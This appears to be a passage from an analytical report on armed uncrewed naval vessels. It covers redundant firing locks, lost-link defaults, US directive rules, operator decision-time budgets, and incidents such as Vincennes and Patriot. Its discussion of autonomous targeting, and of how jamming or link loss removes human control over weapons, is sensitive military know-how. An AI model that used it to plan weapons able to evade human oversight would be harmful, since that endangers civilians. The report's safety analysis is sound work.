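Suppose a tenth of each lock's failures come from a fault that disables all three locks at once. Such a fault occurs in 0.1 × 1/1,000 of demands, or 1 in 10,000. If a fleet's locks faced 10,000 demands a year, all three would fail together about once a year because of the shared fault, compared with about once in 100,000 years if their failures were independent.

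Locks also block some valid shots. The last column below assumes that each lock blocks 5% of them and that these errors are independent.

| Number of locks | Joint failure if independent | Joint failure if a tenth of failures are shared | Valid shots that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 95% |
| 2 | 1 in 1 million | About 1 in 10,000 | 90% |
| 3 | 1 in 1 billion | About 1 in 10,000 | 86% |
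| 4 | 1 in 1 trillion | About 1 in 10,000 | 81% |

With the shared fault, the third lock blocks more valid shots and adds almost no safety. The designer would do better to cut the shared portion of failures from a tenth to a hundredth, which would lower the joint failure rate of three locks to about 1 in 100,000 without blocking any more valid shots. The guide calls for at least two independent safety features, each able to prevent firing alone. On these figures, making the features independent improves safety far more than adding another one.

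Designers sometimes reduce wrongful blocking by using three locks and allowing a shot when at least two permit it. If each lock wrongly blocks 5% of valid shots, about 99% of valid shots would then pass. But voting makes sense only if all three locks measure the same thing, as three position receivers do. If they measured different things, two could outvote the third, and a gun with a valid authorisation inside the permitted area could fire while pointing at its own vessel's mast.

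Several ordinary causes can defeat more than one lock:

- **Shared software.** Three locks that run on one processor, or read the same position data, may all fail with it. The guide mentions a research aircraft whose flight computer crashed on the ground because other code had overwritten safety data in its memory. It recommends storing such data in more than one place and comparing the copies.
- **Wrong settings.** A lock can work perfectly with a boundary that somebody entered incorrectly. Self-tests won't find the error.
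- **Locks left open.** A maintenance crew may bypass a lock for a test and forget to restore it. The guide's rule is to treat an uncrewed system as unsafe until someone has verified that it is safe.
- **Updates after testing.** New software can undo a result that engineers established with the old version.

The guide illustrates the last problem with the Ariane 5 rocket, which was destroyed about 40 seconds into its first flight on 4 June 1996. Its engineers had reused software from the Ariane 4. In the new rocket, a number in one module was too large for the space allotted to it, and the resulting error sent the rocket off course. The module only aligned the navigation system on the launch pad, so it had no purpose in flight.

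A part that was safe in one system may therefore be dangerous in another, so the guide recommends a new safety assessment after every reuse or upgrade. It also recommends that engineers validate anything a system has newly learned before it can affect the system's safety functions. If a USV received a new ship-recognition model every month, engineers would need to renew the evidence for its firing threshold every month too.

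### The Navy's weapon safety review

In the US Navy, the Weapon System Explosives Safety Review Board examines whether a weapon is safe enough for the fleet. The Department of Defense's *Preparation Guide for the Joint Services Weapon Safety Review Safety Data Package* (2014), which lists the board as a joint author with its Army and Air Force counterparts, covers the evidence that a programme submits when more than one service will use a weapon. According to the Department's *DoD Releases Updated Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2022), the 2021 update to the guide on uncrewed systems was partly meant to better support the services' safety reviews.

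An outside review is most useful for catching the failures a design team is most likely to miss, such as two supposedly independent locks sharing a power supply. The board's conclusions about particular armed USVs do not appear to be public, so outsiders cannot check which faults it found or what it accepted.

Part of the 2021 guide is also out of date, because its rules on weapon release refer to the 2012 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. The January 2023 version, which the think tank CNAS (2023) published with annotations, cancelled the earlier one. The guide's references to who must approve a weapon need checking against the newer text, but its engineering advice on arming and firing circuits does not depend on them.

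### Aegis and Phalanx

Crewed warships have used preset firing conditions for decades. Phalanx, a 20 mm gun with its own radars, entered US Navy service in 1980 as a last defence against missiles. In automatic mode, it searches for objects whose speed and course match those of an incoming missile and fires without a further order. It does not establish who owns the object. The crew can stop it with a hold-fire control.

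Aegis, the combat system on American cruisers and destroyers, gives the crew more choice. They write rules, called doctrine statements, that pair conditions such as a track's range, speed, bearing and identity with a response. The system may alert the crew, or it may prepare a shot and wait for approval. In its most automatic mode, it launches a missile unless someone intervenes. One ship can therefore use approval control for aircraft and veto control for low-flying missiles at the same time. A key-operated fire inhibit switch can also break the firing circuit, regardless of the software's commands.

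American air-defence crews distinguish between two orders to stop. "Cease fire" stops further launches but lets missiles already in flight continue to their targets. "Hold fire", the emergency order, also requires the crew to try to destroy or divert missiles in the air. A USV that fires missiles would need both commands, because an operator who recognises a friendly ship after launch needs a way to try to stop the missile in flight as well as prevent another launch.

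Preset conditions can suit the threat but fail to account for something nearby. In February 1991, during an Iraqi missile attack in the Gulf, the battleship USS *Missouri* released chaff, a cloud of metallic strips that confuses radar. The frigate USS *Jarrett* had its Phalanx in automatic mode. The Phalanx fired at the chaff, and several rounds hit the *Missouri*.

Navies accept automatic fire from Aegis and Phalanx under narrow conditions, but these systems are a weak precedent for a USV that patrols among small boats. Harmless boats often approach an anchorage at 30 knots, while few harmless objects fly towards a warship just above the waves at the speed of a missile. When the US Navy adapted Phalanx to fire on small boats, it added a thermal camera so that an operator could see and identify the target.

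On a destroyer, the crew is also part of the safety system, because a sailor can turn the inhibit key by hand. On a USV, the equivalent switch has to respond to a radio message or to the boat's own timers and fault detectors, so it loses some of the independence that makes it valuable on a crewed ship.

### Writing human limits into a mission

A USV that will be away for days needs fuller orders than a few rules about speed and range. Brutzman, Blais and Wu (2020), in *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems*, set out a way to write and check such orders. The work took place at the US Naval Postgraduate School with funding from the arms maker Raytheon, which employed Wu as an engineer. It has three steps:

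1. People write the mission orders as an ontology, a formal vocabulary that defines things such as vessels, areas and permissions and the relations between them. People can read the result and software can process it.
2. Software checks whether the orders are logically consistent.
3. The team runs the orders in a simulation, corrects them and repeats the process until they are ready for use.

Suppose the orders forbid lethal force without authorisation, but a branch written for sudden attacks goes straight from detecting a boat to firing at it. A person reading a long set of orders might miss the contradiction, but a logic check could find it before the vessel sailed. The check would not detect that someone had drawn the permitted area around the wrong bay, because the orders can still be consistent with each other.

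Brutzman, Blais and Wu applied the method to four naval scenarios of increasing difficulty. In the first, an uncrewed vehicle helps recover a sailor who has fallen overboard. In the second, it finds and follows a drifting lifeboat. In the third, it must overtake pirates attacking a merchant ship, warn them, and use lethal force if the situation justifies it.

In the hardest scenario, an adversary arranges for radio and radar signals typical of a warship to come from a hospital ship. In one version, the defenders immediately send a swarm of robots, which attacks a friendly or neutral ship by mistake, and the study calls the result a war crime. In the other version, the deception fails because the orders rule out an automatic counterattack and require a person to confirm the identification and authorise lethal force.

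A fixed ban on attacking hospital ships would not be enough by itself in this case. The ban applies only if the system identifies the contact as a hospital ship, and a match with a military radar would normally count as evidence that the contact is hostile. A rule that requires confirmation for every target still works if the software misidentifies this one.

The team used the scenarios to derive four levels of qualification for uncrewed systems. A system at the lowest level may do lifesaving work close to its commander. A system at the highest level may use lethal force in waters where an enemy is trying to deceive it, but only with human confirmation and authorisation. Brutzman and colleagues recommend that the Navy test and qualify uncrewed systems for particular missions, much as it qualifies sailors.

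They conclude that people can keep control of uncrewed systems over long distances and periods, even when an enemy disrupts communications, if the orders are well defined and the messages are secure. To secure the messages, they propose encryption and the use of digital signatures, which let a vessel check who sent an order. They also suggest that a tamper-resistant shared record could reveal missing messages.

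The conclusion is plausible, but a finding that the method is feasible is weaker evidence than a measured error rate. A simulation tests only the deceptions its designers thought of. Protection in the hospital-ship scenario also ultimately depends on a person's confirmation, so the vessel must hold its fire if it cannot reach that person.

### A drone confined by a map

A trial in Sweden in January 2026 tested a much simpler human-set limit on a real weapon. According to InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі штучним інтелектом сам обрав ціль* (2026), people set the mission's parameters and started the system, a small BAE Systems drone called ALMA running AI from the Swedish company Scaleout. The drone detected several objects on a test range, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive on it. A pilot stood by with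 a continuous link but did not step in.

People also limited where the drone could act. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, reported that the drone relied on a human-drawn map. In this report's terms, the map is an area lock, and the drone chose its own target within the mapped area.

There is little evidence for the strike. InternetUA notes that BAE's press release about the three-day event did not mention the strike. Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) describes a winter test at Karlskoga, the town where BAE held its event, in which a drone pursued its target with no operator in the loop. But it names a different aircraft and different target vehicles, and mentions neither a map nor a weapon release. It may describe a separate flight, so it does not confirm the strike.

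A map is a strong safeguard on a test range, because the organisers can keep people out and know what every object inside it is. It would be weaker at sea, because a navy can draw a box around the approach to an anchorage, but a ferry or a fishing boat can enter the box after the operator has approved it. The map would still keep the weapon from firing outside the box, but other locks would have to protect those vessels.

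The published accounts also leave out how the drone enforced the boundary on its map. A separate program could have checked the boundary and blocked the release, as the American guidance recommends. If the same software chose the target and checked the boundary, one fault could have caused both functions to fail.

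## Who authorises fire on vessels used so far, and what happens when the link is lost

Locks limit when a weapon can fire, but a person or the system still has to give the order. Navies and manufacturers tend to publish video of the hit and far less about the decision to fire.

Four firings since 2023 allow a rough comparison. During the exercise Digital Talon, the US Navy fired live weapons from uncrewed boats in international waters around the Arabian Peninsula, according to the defence publisher Janes (Fabey, 2023). At RIMPAC, a multinational exercise in the Pacific, a crewless sailing vessel from the American company Saildrone fired two live missiles, according to *Lockheed carries out missile launches directly from a drone boat* (Amir, 2026). Ukraine's navy announced on 12 September 2026 that its Sargan-3000 boat had destroyed a Russian drone boat, a claim reported the same day in *First-Ever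 Kill Of A Drone Boat By Another Drone Boat* (Altman and Ellis-Jones, 2026). The arms maker BAE Systems tested its Nautomate control software on an armed fast boat, and *BAE Systems tests autonomous weapon control on retrofitted fast boat* (Bahtic, 2026) described the results in November.

| | Digital Talon, 2023 | Saildrone, 2026 | Sargan-3000, 2026 | Nautomate, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who found the target | Crewed and uncrewed vessels together | Not established | The USV, by Ukraine's account | Not stated for the live firing |
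| Who identified it | Crewed and uncrewed vessels together | Not established | Not established | A human operator |
| Who authorised fire | An operator ashore | Not established | Not established | A human operator |
| What the software then did | Not stated | Not established | Not established | Aimed and fired the gun |
| Reported result | Direct hits at every firing | Two missiles launched | Russian boat sunk | Direct hits at about 1 km |
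| Who says so | US Navy | Trade press | Ukrainian Navy | BAE Systems |

There is no evidence that software decided by itself to fire in any of the four firings. In Digital Talon, a person made at least the decision to fire by remote control. In the Nautomate trial, the system aimed automatically after a person had approved the target. The other two firings could have used either arrangement, though the evidence does not rule out an autonomous decision.

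### Missiles from uncrewed boats

On 23 October 2023 a T38 Devil Ray, a fast boat from the American company MARTAC, launched small guided munitions at a target boat. An operator at a Navy operations centre ashore made the engagement decisions. Fabey describes the launch as the first use of lethal munitions from USVs in the Middle East. The Navy had already launched a much larger SM-6 missile from the uncrewed ship *Ranger* in 2021.

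The Navy said the boat scored direct hits each time "during multiple firing events", but did not say how many there were. If there were three firings, three hits would be consistent with a true hit rate as low as 37%, at 95% confidence. The target was a stand-in for the enemy, so the exercise tested the weapon and the link better than it tested anyone's ability to tell a hostile boat from a fishing boat.

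The weapon was a small flying munition with its own camera. The operator can normally call off an attack by this type after launch, provided that the link to the munition holds. That link may fail even if the link to the boat still works.

The Saildrone launches are good evidence that the missile, launcher and vessel work together, but they do not show who or what authorised fire, because a missile leaves its launcher in the same way whether a person or a program sent the command. Arming Saildrones also makes their capture more serious, since the ones that Iranian ships took in 2022 were unarmed.

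### Automatic aim in the Nautomate trial

BAE fitted Nautomate to a 14-metre P38 interceptor, an Omani-built boat that can reach 60 knots and was not designed for autonomous operation. In one scenario, the boat patrolled an area, picked out a vessel playing the threat and chased it under software control. In the other, a human operator identified the target as a threat and authorised the engagement. The software then aimed and fired a gun on a Seahawk mount from the British company MSI. BAE says the mount had permission to fire only at the designated target.

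BAE reported direct hits from about 1 km using its software. A former Royal Marine working the mount by hand had to get within about 500 m for comparable results. A target looks half as wide at twice the distance, so on these figures the software roughly halved the aiming error. That is plausible, since a computer can correct for a rolling deck many times a second. But the comparison used only one gunner, BAE was reporting on its own product, and the reported results omit the number of rounds fired, the number of hits and the target's speed.

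BAE also says the software used less ammunition and maintained its performance at speed in difficult seas. Firing fewer rounds matters for safety as well as cost, because any that miss carry on towards whatever is behind the target.

Better aim extends the range at which a vessel can hit a target but doesn't improve identification. With the camera from the earlier worked example, a target 2 m high covers 80 pixels at 500 m but only 40 at 1 km, and a raised hand or a white flag shrinks in proportion. A navy that used the extra range to fire sooner would have a less detailed image of the target when it fired.

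An operator could instead use the extra range to wait before firing. A boat approaching at 30 knots takes about 32 seconds to get from 1 km to 500 m. A crew that can hit only at 500 m needs that time to get into position, but an operator whose gun can already hit at 1 km can use it to look at the boat. Whether the operator fires early or waits depends on the orders, which the trial didn't test.

Software chose a vessel to chase in one scenario and hit a vessel that a person had chosen in the other. Combining the two would produce most of an autonomous weapon. The main thing missing would be identification good enough to trust, on which BAE reported no figures. The approval step is therefore an important safeguard, but it depends on how the owner chooses to run the system.

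### Gunfire between drone boats

The Sargan-3000 carried a 12.7 mm machine gun on a Protector remote weapon station. *The first USV duel* (2026) relays the Ukrainian account that the Sargan-3000 detected a Russian boat of an improved Orcan type and destroyed it with direct gunfire.

A person most likely aimed and fired the gun while watching a screen, since remote weapon stations are designed for that. But BAE's Seahawk is also a remote weapon station, and in that trial software fired it. Ukraine's footage of the sinking isn't enough to establish whether a person or software fired the gun. The footage also comes from one side in a war, and it is unclear from the article whether it shows an unscripted clash or an opportunistic encounter.

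Hitting an uncrewed boat kills nobody, but this could justify a lower firing threshold only if the shooter already knows the boat is uncrewed. Ukraine and Russia both operate small, low boats in the Black Sea, so an operator could also sink a boat from their own side, particularly if it was keeping radio silence.

Much of the combat use of armed USVs has involved explosive boats. *The first USV duel* lists Ukraine's boats among the weapons that forced Russia to move its most valuable Black Sea warships east to Novorossiysk. The British military's shipping-information centre reported that a USV struck the tanker *MKD Vyom* in the Gulf of Oman, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *The Latest Sign Killer Robots Are Destined To Rule The Waves*. The report does not establish who authorised the final run or whether a person was steering at the end.

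### How a link fails

An operator ashore can authorise fire only over a working link. Jamming is the best-known cause of a lost link. Radio signals weaken with the square of distance, so if the operator's transmitter is 20 km from the boat and an equally powerful jammer is 2 km away, the jamming arrives 100 times as strong. Directional antennas and frequency changes reduce that advantage, but links still tend to fail close to the enemy, where most decisions to fire arise.

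The curve of the Earth can also block a direct radio link. An antenna 3 m above the water loses contact with a 30 m mast at about 30 km, a distance a boat covers in just over half an hour at 30 knots. Beyond that, the boat needs a satellite or a relay aircraft, and either can fail. Admiral Daryl Caudle, the head of the US Navy, told a symposium in Venice in October 2026 that what uncrewed systems had done on land in Ukraine would be harder to repeat across 5,000 nautical miles of Pacific (Shephard, *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?*).

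Commanders sometimes cut the link themselves by ordering radio silence, because a USV that transmits video can give away its position. The boat can usually still receive, so an order to cancel an attack can reach it even though the operator can't see what it is doing. This is much better than being jammed, and designers should treat the two cases differently.

The controlling ship may also sink. Jamming usually ends, but a boat waiting for a signal from a destroyed ship will wait until its fuel runs out. The navy has to name a successor in advance, and the successor needs the digital keys to command the boat and an up-to-date picture of what the boat's sensors detect.

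That problem became more pressing in October 2026, when the US Navy deployed a USV with a carrier strike group for the first time. According to Shephard, the Navy has not disclosed which vessel it sent or what it carries. However, the acting Navy secretary, Hung Cao, said, "Imagine having more guns out there".

The boat also has to detect when it has lost contact. Commonly, the operator's station sends a short message every second, and the boat declares the link lost after several fail to arrive. Suppose one message in ten goes missing at random (an invented rate). A boat that declares the link lost after two missing messages in a row will do so about every two minutes. If it waits for five in a row, it will do so less than once a day.

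Under veto control, waiting longer to declare the link lost is dangerous. If the operator has 15 seconds to cancel a shot but the boat takes 20 seconds to detect that the link is lost, the gun can fire after a countdown that nobody could have interrupted. The time limit for declaring the link lost must be shorter than the countdown, preferably much shorter. Better still, the gun could require a fresh reply from the operator's station just before it fires, although an automatic reply doesn't prove that anyone is watching.

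### What the boat does without a link

Somebody has to choose the boat's default behaviour before it sails. Work published by the Modern War Institute, at the US Army's academy at West Point, calls for giving machines encoded boundaries, abort rules and conditions for continuing, rerouting, waiting or engaging. These orders have to cover both the weapon and the boat's movement, because a boat can hold fire while it stays on watch or keep its gun active on the way home.

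Holding fire when the link is lost is the safest default for everyone nearby. If the guard boat loses its link while an unknown motor boat is 2 km away, it does not fire, so a harbour pilot who has strayed into the area is not shot. But an opponent can also jam the link to stop the guard boat from firing, then sink it or tow it away.

A navy can accept that when it risks only an empty boat, but less easily when the boat is protecting a ship with people aboard. If the navy relies on one jammable gun to protect them, though, no default for a lost link will fix that weakness.

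Losing the link is also poor evidence of an attack. In the US Navy exercise with four large USVs, most of the crews' interventions were because of communications equipment or for convenience. A vessel set to treat a lost link as hostile would often be responding to a fault in its own radio.

A boat that turns back after losing its link can regain contact by moving away from the jammer or coming back over the horizon. It is also less likely to be captured. But whoever is jamming the radio may be jamming satellite navigation too, so the boat needs another way to find its position. A predictable route home can lead an enemy to the controlling ship, and turning back leaves any anchorage the boat was guarding without that protection. The boat also needs another destination in case the controlling ship has sunk.

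The gun should normally stay locked while a boat returns without a link, because the boat will probably pass friendly ships and harmless traffic, and nobody will be able to correct a mistake. An explosive boat is harder to handle because the hull is the weapon. Its designers need a way to make the charge safe before it gets home, and the people meeting it need a way to confirm that the charge is safe.

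One option is to let the boat finish an attack on a target that an operator approved before the link dropped. An enemy then can't escape by jamming the link at the last moment. This helps most with weapons that would be useless if they aborted whenever contact failed close to the target.

The danger grows with the time between approval and impact. A short burst from a gun is over in seconds, but an explosive boat running at 40 knots takes about eight minutes to cover 10 km. In that time the target may surrender or a ferry may cross the boat's path, and the original approval covered neither event.

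The default is therefore easier to defend for a gun already firing at a confirmed target, or for an attack on a large enemy warship that the software can keep recognising. It is a poor choice for a long approach to a small boat among other small boats. A sensible default would put a short time limit on the approval and cancel it if the uncrewed vessel lost track of the target.

A boat set to engage within a preset area attacks targets there without further human approval. Jamming the link therefore no longer protects an attacker, and the boat can respond without delay. The Congressional Research Service says militaries are interested in autonomous weapons generally because they could operate where communications are degraded or denied.

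The danger of attacking every vessel depends mostly on who else enters the area. In the earlier invented example, 1 vessel in 100 is hostile and a wrongful shot is 99 times as bad as letting an attacker through. If the boat attacks all 100 vessels, it does 9,801 units of harm to prevent 1. If 999 vessels in 1,000 are hostile, attacking all 1,000 does 99 units of harm and prevents 999. A rule of attacking everything can therefore rarely make sense except in waters where almost every vessel is hostile.

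An identification requirement helps a great deal, but the default then depends on the software's error rate, with no operator to catch a mistake. The boundary also needs an end time, or a boat that never regains contact could still be enforcing it after a ceasefire, when fishing boats return.

Whatever the default, the link may come back after a few seconds. For such cases, an article from the Modern War Institute proposes a rule: "Contract immediately, but recover deliberately." A weapon would lose its permissions as soon as the evidence for them degraded, and would regain them only after new evidence had accumulated. On the guard boat, that could mean a fresh picture for the operator, a new identification and a new arm command.

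Requiring a new approval to fire after the link is lost is a good rule, but frequent short outages could keep a boat disarmed for much of the time. If the link drops ten times an hour and each recovery takes two minutes, the gun is out of use for at least 20 minutes in every hour. That would justify spending money on the link, but the old approval should still not revive by itself.

### What two manufacturers said in 2026

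At Sea-Air-Space 2026, a naval trade fair in Maryland, the Daily Caller News Foundation interviewed two American companies about lost communications links. Its article reported that their boats could operate without human input if jamming cut communications. "Operate" could mean anything from steering home to sinking a ship, so the quotations are a better guide than the article's summary.

Scientific Systems makes the Venom, a boat more than 30 feet long that it developed for one-way attack. Andrew Loiselle, a retired rear admiral who advises the company, suggested that a buyer could send out 1,000 of them, each patrolling about a square mile. He also described a defensive use, in which the Navy would set up a "geographic fence": "If anything comes in there, hit it."

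Taken literally, Loiselle's statement describes the preset-area default with no identification, but it leaves out how this would work. Loiselle may have assumed that the Navy would clear the area first, that the software would check what had entered, or that a person would approve each attack. Loiselle separately dismissed products that don't work without communications, because "everybody's jamming everything". The article places the two remarks close together, but Loiselle isn't quoted as promising that the Venom would attack inside the fence after losing its link.

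The idea works badly in ordinary waters. Suppose one harmless vessel a week enters each boat's block (an invented rate). A fleet of 1,000 boats would then meet about 143 a day and, under the literal rule, attack them all. Even if software wrongly classed only 1 in 10,000 as hostile, the fleet would attack a harmless vessel about every 70 days. The reporter, not the company, warned that civilian or hospital ships might enter such an area, and the warning is fair.

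The plan would also need more than a fence to satisfy current US policy. *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre, 2023) concludes that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. A fence limits the area, but someone must still set the time limit. The Navy had not bought any Venoms when the remark was published, so it describes how a customer might use the boat, not an existing operation.

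BlackSea Technologies showed its 16-foot Chaser with a mock 30 mm cannon and a mock Hellfire launcher. Brian Fitzpatrick, its president of maritime systems, said that after losing communications the boat "can continue to its mission depending on what the mission is". An operator who still has a link can recall the boat or give it another job.

The reporter took this to mean that a Chaser out of contact could complete a mission that "may include offensive actions". Fitzpatrick isn't quoted as saying that. The mission could be reconnaissance, or an attack on a target that somebody had already approved, and a boat can continue on its route with its gun locked. The inference is a reasonable warning about what the equipment might allow, but it isn't evidence that BlackSea has built or tested a system that decides autonomously to fire.

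Fitzpatrick also said, "we're not building killer robots", then added, "Right?" The denial doesn't clarify much either, because people use "killer robot" for very different weapons. It would be more useful to know whether a Chaser that loses its link can select a new target, and whether the buyer can change that setting. BlackSea says it has delivered 300 of the Chaser's predecessor, the GARC, to the US Navy, so the answer could apply to those boats too if the two models share software.

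### The directive's rule on lost communications

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons used to have an explicit rule for a lost or degraded link. The 2012 version required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed so that, "in the event of degraded or lost communications", they would not select and attack any target that an authorised operator had not already selected. This matches the default of finishing an authorised attack.

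The clause comes from a cancelled document and is no longer current policy. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (January 2023) does not include it.

The nearest replacement applies to any failure to stay within limits. Weapons must complete engagements within a time, an area and other constraints that match what commanders and operators intend. If they can't, they must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement". A boat with no link can't obtain that input, so it must end the engagement when it reaches a limit, but this rule doesn't require it to do so just because it has lost the link.

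The definitions still cover part of what the old clause covered. A semi-autonomous weapon that could choose new targets after losing contact would be autonomous in that mode and would ordinarily need approval from senior officials. Weapons had to meet the 2012 rule only to avoid that senior review, so officials could already approve exceptions. The deletion therefore changed less than it first appears to, although designers lost a plain instruction that was easy to test.

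The position is less clear for veto control. The Department of Defense defines an operator-supervised weapon as one that operators can stop even after a "weapon system failure", and it lists "communications degradation" among the causes of failure. These definitions suggest that people must be able to stop the weapon even when communications degrade. Nobody can send a stop order over a dead link, so the obvious way to comply is a gun that holds fire by itself when the link is lost.

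That is an inference from two definitions, and a manufacturer could reply that degraded communications still count as communications. The ambiguity matters because the 2023 text relaxed the rules for the vessels it affects most. As Scharre points out, the Pentagon can now put an operator-supervised autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vessel to defend it against objects such as boats or missiles, without the special approval previously required. If an attacker jammed the link at the start of an attack, the operator could no longer supervise the weapon meant to stop it.

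The update the White House ordered in June 2026 could clear this up with one sentence, but a stricter rule on lost links looks unlikely. DefenseScoop describes the order as reversing multiple Biden-era oversight requirements and pushing the military to adopt AI faster.

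## Whether a person can intervene in time

An operator with a working link, a stop button and the authority to press it can still act too late. A navy can work out much of that risk before the boat sails by comparing how long the target takes to arrive with how long the operator needs to decide.

### The time budget

The time available depends on where the sensors identify the target, where the last useful shot has to happen, and how fast the target is closing:

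time available = (identification range − last useful firing range) / closing speed

The system first uses part of the available time to confirm the identification with further sensor readings. Sending the picture to the operator and the answer back over the link then takes more of it, and the operator has only the remaining time to decide.

Suppose the guard boat's camera identifies a 60-knot boat at 3.1 km, the range in the earlier example, and the gun must stop it by 1 km. The boat covers about 31 metres a second, so it crosses the 2.1 km in about 68 seconds. If the sensors need 10 seconds to confirm the identification and the link takes 2 seconds each way (invented figures, like the others in this example), the operator has 54 seconds.

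An operator who has 54 seconds and needs 25 to judge each contact can judge one boat with 29 seconds to spare, or two in a row with 4 seconds to spare. Judging three would take 75 seconds, 21 more than the operator has.

The weapon's travel time also reduces the time the operator has to intervene. A machine-gun bullet covers 1 km in about two seconds, which makes little difference. A missile that took 10 seconds would have to be launched while the target was still 1.3 km away, and the operator would lose most of those 10 seconds.

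The identification range is the weakest figure in the time budget, because the chance of identifying the boat was only 50% at 3.1 km and reached 95% at about 1.5 km. The table shows how many seconds are left for judgment at each range, and how many contacts an operator could judge one after another.

| Closing speed | Identification at 3.1 km | Identification at 1.5 km |
|---|---|---|
| 30 knots | 122 seconds, four contacts | 18 seconds, none |
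| 45 knots | 77 seconds, three contacts | 8 seconds, none |
| 60 knots | 54 seconds, two contacts | 2 seconds, none |

On these figures, an operator who waits for a reliable identification does not have time to finish assessing even a 30-knot boat. The operator can start earlier by watching the boat's track before it is close enough to identify. This helps the operator judge the boat's conduct, such as whether it has answered a radio call, but not determine what the boat is.

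Detecting a target farther away gives a person much more time to intervene than speeding up the communications link. Halving the link delay would save 2 seconds, while a second boat with a camera 2 km farther out would add about 65 seconds if the target approaches at 60 knots.

### When the answer comes too late

If three boats approach together, the operator's decision on the third reaches the guard boat 89 seconds after identification. Under approval control, the gun has not yet fired at the third boat, which is now about 350 m away. Under veto control, the gun fired at it 21 seconds earlier, before anyone had finished examining it.

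A navy that chooses between approval control and veto control is also choosing who bears the risk of a slow answer. Under approval control, the navy may lose its guard boat or the ship behind it if the third boat is an attacker. If the third boat is the harbour pilot's launch, a delay under veto control may kill the people aboard.

A short countdown makes veto control worse than it needs to be. The guard boat in the first example alerted its operator 15 seconds before firing, which is too late for an operator who needs 25 seconds. The alert should go out as soon as the sensors identify the target, so that the operator has all the available time to respond. Designers could also make the gun hold fire unless the operator has at least opened the picture, although that would be close to approval control.

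Some weapons give the operator more time, because a person can still call them off after launch:

- Nobody can recall bullets, shells, unguided rockets or most "fire and forget" missiles.
- A missile that follows a laser spot may miss harmlessly if the operator moves the spot onto empty water.
- With a working link, an operator can abort some missiles and small attack drones. A drone flying at 150 km/h takes four minutes to cover 10 km, so the operator can keep watching for most of that time.
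- An explosive boat can turn away until shortly before impact, again only if it can receive the order.

Recall moves the deadline from launch to just before impact. It doesn't remove the deadline, and the operator still has to notice the mistake.

### One operator, several boats

Navies hope to save on crews by having one person supervise several vessels, which puts several contacts in the same queue even when no single boat is busy. Suppose each boat refers a contact to its operator once every five minutes on average, at random, and each takes 25 seconds. A standard formula from queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives the average wait before the operator starts on a new contact:

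average wait = *b* × 25 seconds / (2 × (1 − *b*))

where *b* is the fraction of the time that the operator is busy.

| Boats per operator | Operator busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33% | 6 seconds |
| 8 | 67% | 25 seconds |
| 10 | 83% | 63 seconds |

If 54 seconds are available and an operator needs 25 of them to judge a contact, the contact can wait at most 29 seconds. With eight boats, the average wait seems to fall just within that limit, but many contacts would wait longer and miss the deadline. With ten boats, even the average wait is far over the limit.

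The real situation would probably be worse, because attackers tend to arrive together rather than at random, and an operator who switches boats needs time to work out where the new one is and what surrounds it. A navy that tested its operators on quiet days, when they looked idle two-thirds of the time, could easily conclude that each had capacity to spare.

### USS *Vincennes*, 1988

More time does not guarantee a better decision. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf. The attack killed 290 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. The ship had the Aegis combat system, but its captain, Will Rogers, made the decision to fire.

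The fullest official account is the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). Its investigators had the ship's data tapes, but not the airliner's wreckage or flight recorder. The tapes show that the airliner climbed steadily from take-off and transmitted only a civilian identification code, but the ship's crew came to believe it was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards them.

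The first mistake came when an operator selected the airliner on a console but left the device that reads identification codes trained on the area around the airfield for almost 90 seconds. Civil and military aircraft shared that airfield, and a military aircraft on the ground there may have sent the code that the operator attached to the airliner. A sailor then checked the airline timetable and reported no such flight. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* attributes this error partly to the darkness in the control room, a difference in time zones and the flight's late departure.

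The second mistake came 20 to 30 seconds before Rogers decided to fire, when a petty officer began reporting that the aircraft was descending. The officer advising Rogers on air threats passed this on without checking a nearby console that showed the aircraft climbing. "I had no reason to doubt them," the officer testified. The large screens that the senior officers shared could not show altitude in real time.

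The *Vincennes* detected the airliner about seven minutes before Rogers decided to fire. Rogers had known of a possible threat for about 3 minutes 40 seconds, more than three times the 68 seconds in the invented case, though the final decision took less than a minute. But the ship was also fighting Iranian gunboats. One of its guns had jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots had thrown books and equipment around the control room. When somebody stood up and suggested that the aircraft might be a commercial airliner, Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge it and the engagement went on.

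Navy medical specialists suggested that "scenario fulfillment" played a part, meaning that people who expect an attack may unconsciously distort data to fit that expectation. The investigation found that Aegis had worked as designed, and that Rogers might not have fired if the system's data had been his only source of information.

Senior officers disagreed about how much the false altitude reports mattered. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the last one "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was decisive, because an aircraft at the true altitude could still have attacked. The investigators recommended no disciplinary action and said that Iran shared responsibility. The US military was judging its own conduct, so the report is better evidence of what the instruments recorded than of who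 was to blame.

The altitude error is the most useful part of the case for an armed USV. The correct figure was available on the ship throughout, but not on the screen the decision-makers were watching. An operator ashore sees only what the link delivers, so the few facts that could change the decision need to be clearly displayed. If the contact is a small boat, those might be whether it is slowing down, whether it has turned away and how old the displayed information is.

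### Patriot, 2003

Patriot air-defence crews faced the opposite problem in 2003 because the system's label was wrong. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) describes how an American Patriot battery in Kuwait destroyed a Tornado jet returning from Iraq on 22 March 2003, killing both crew.

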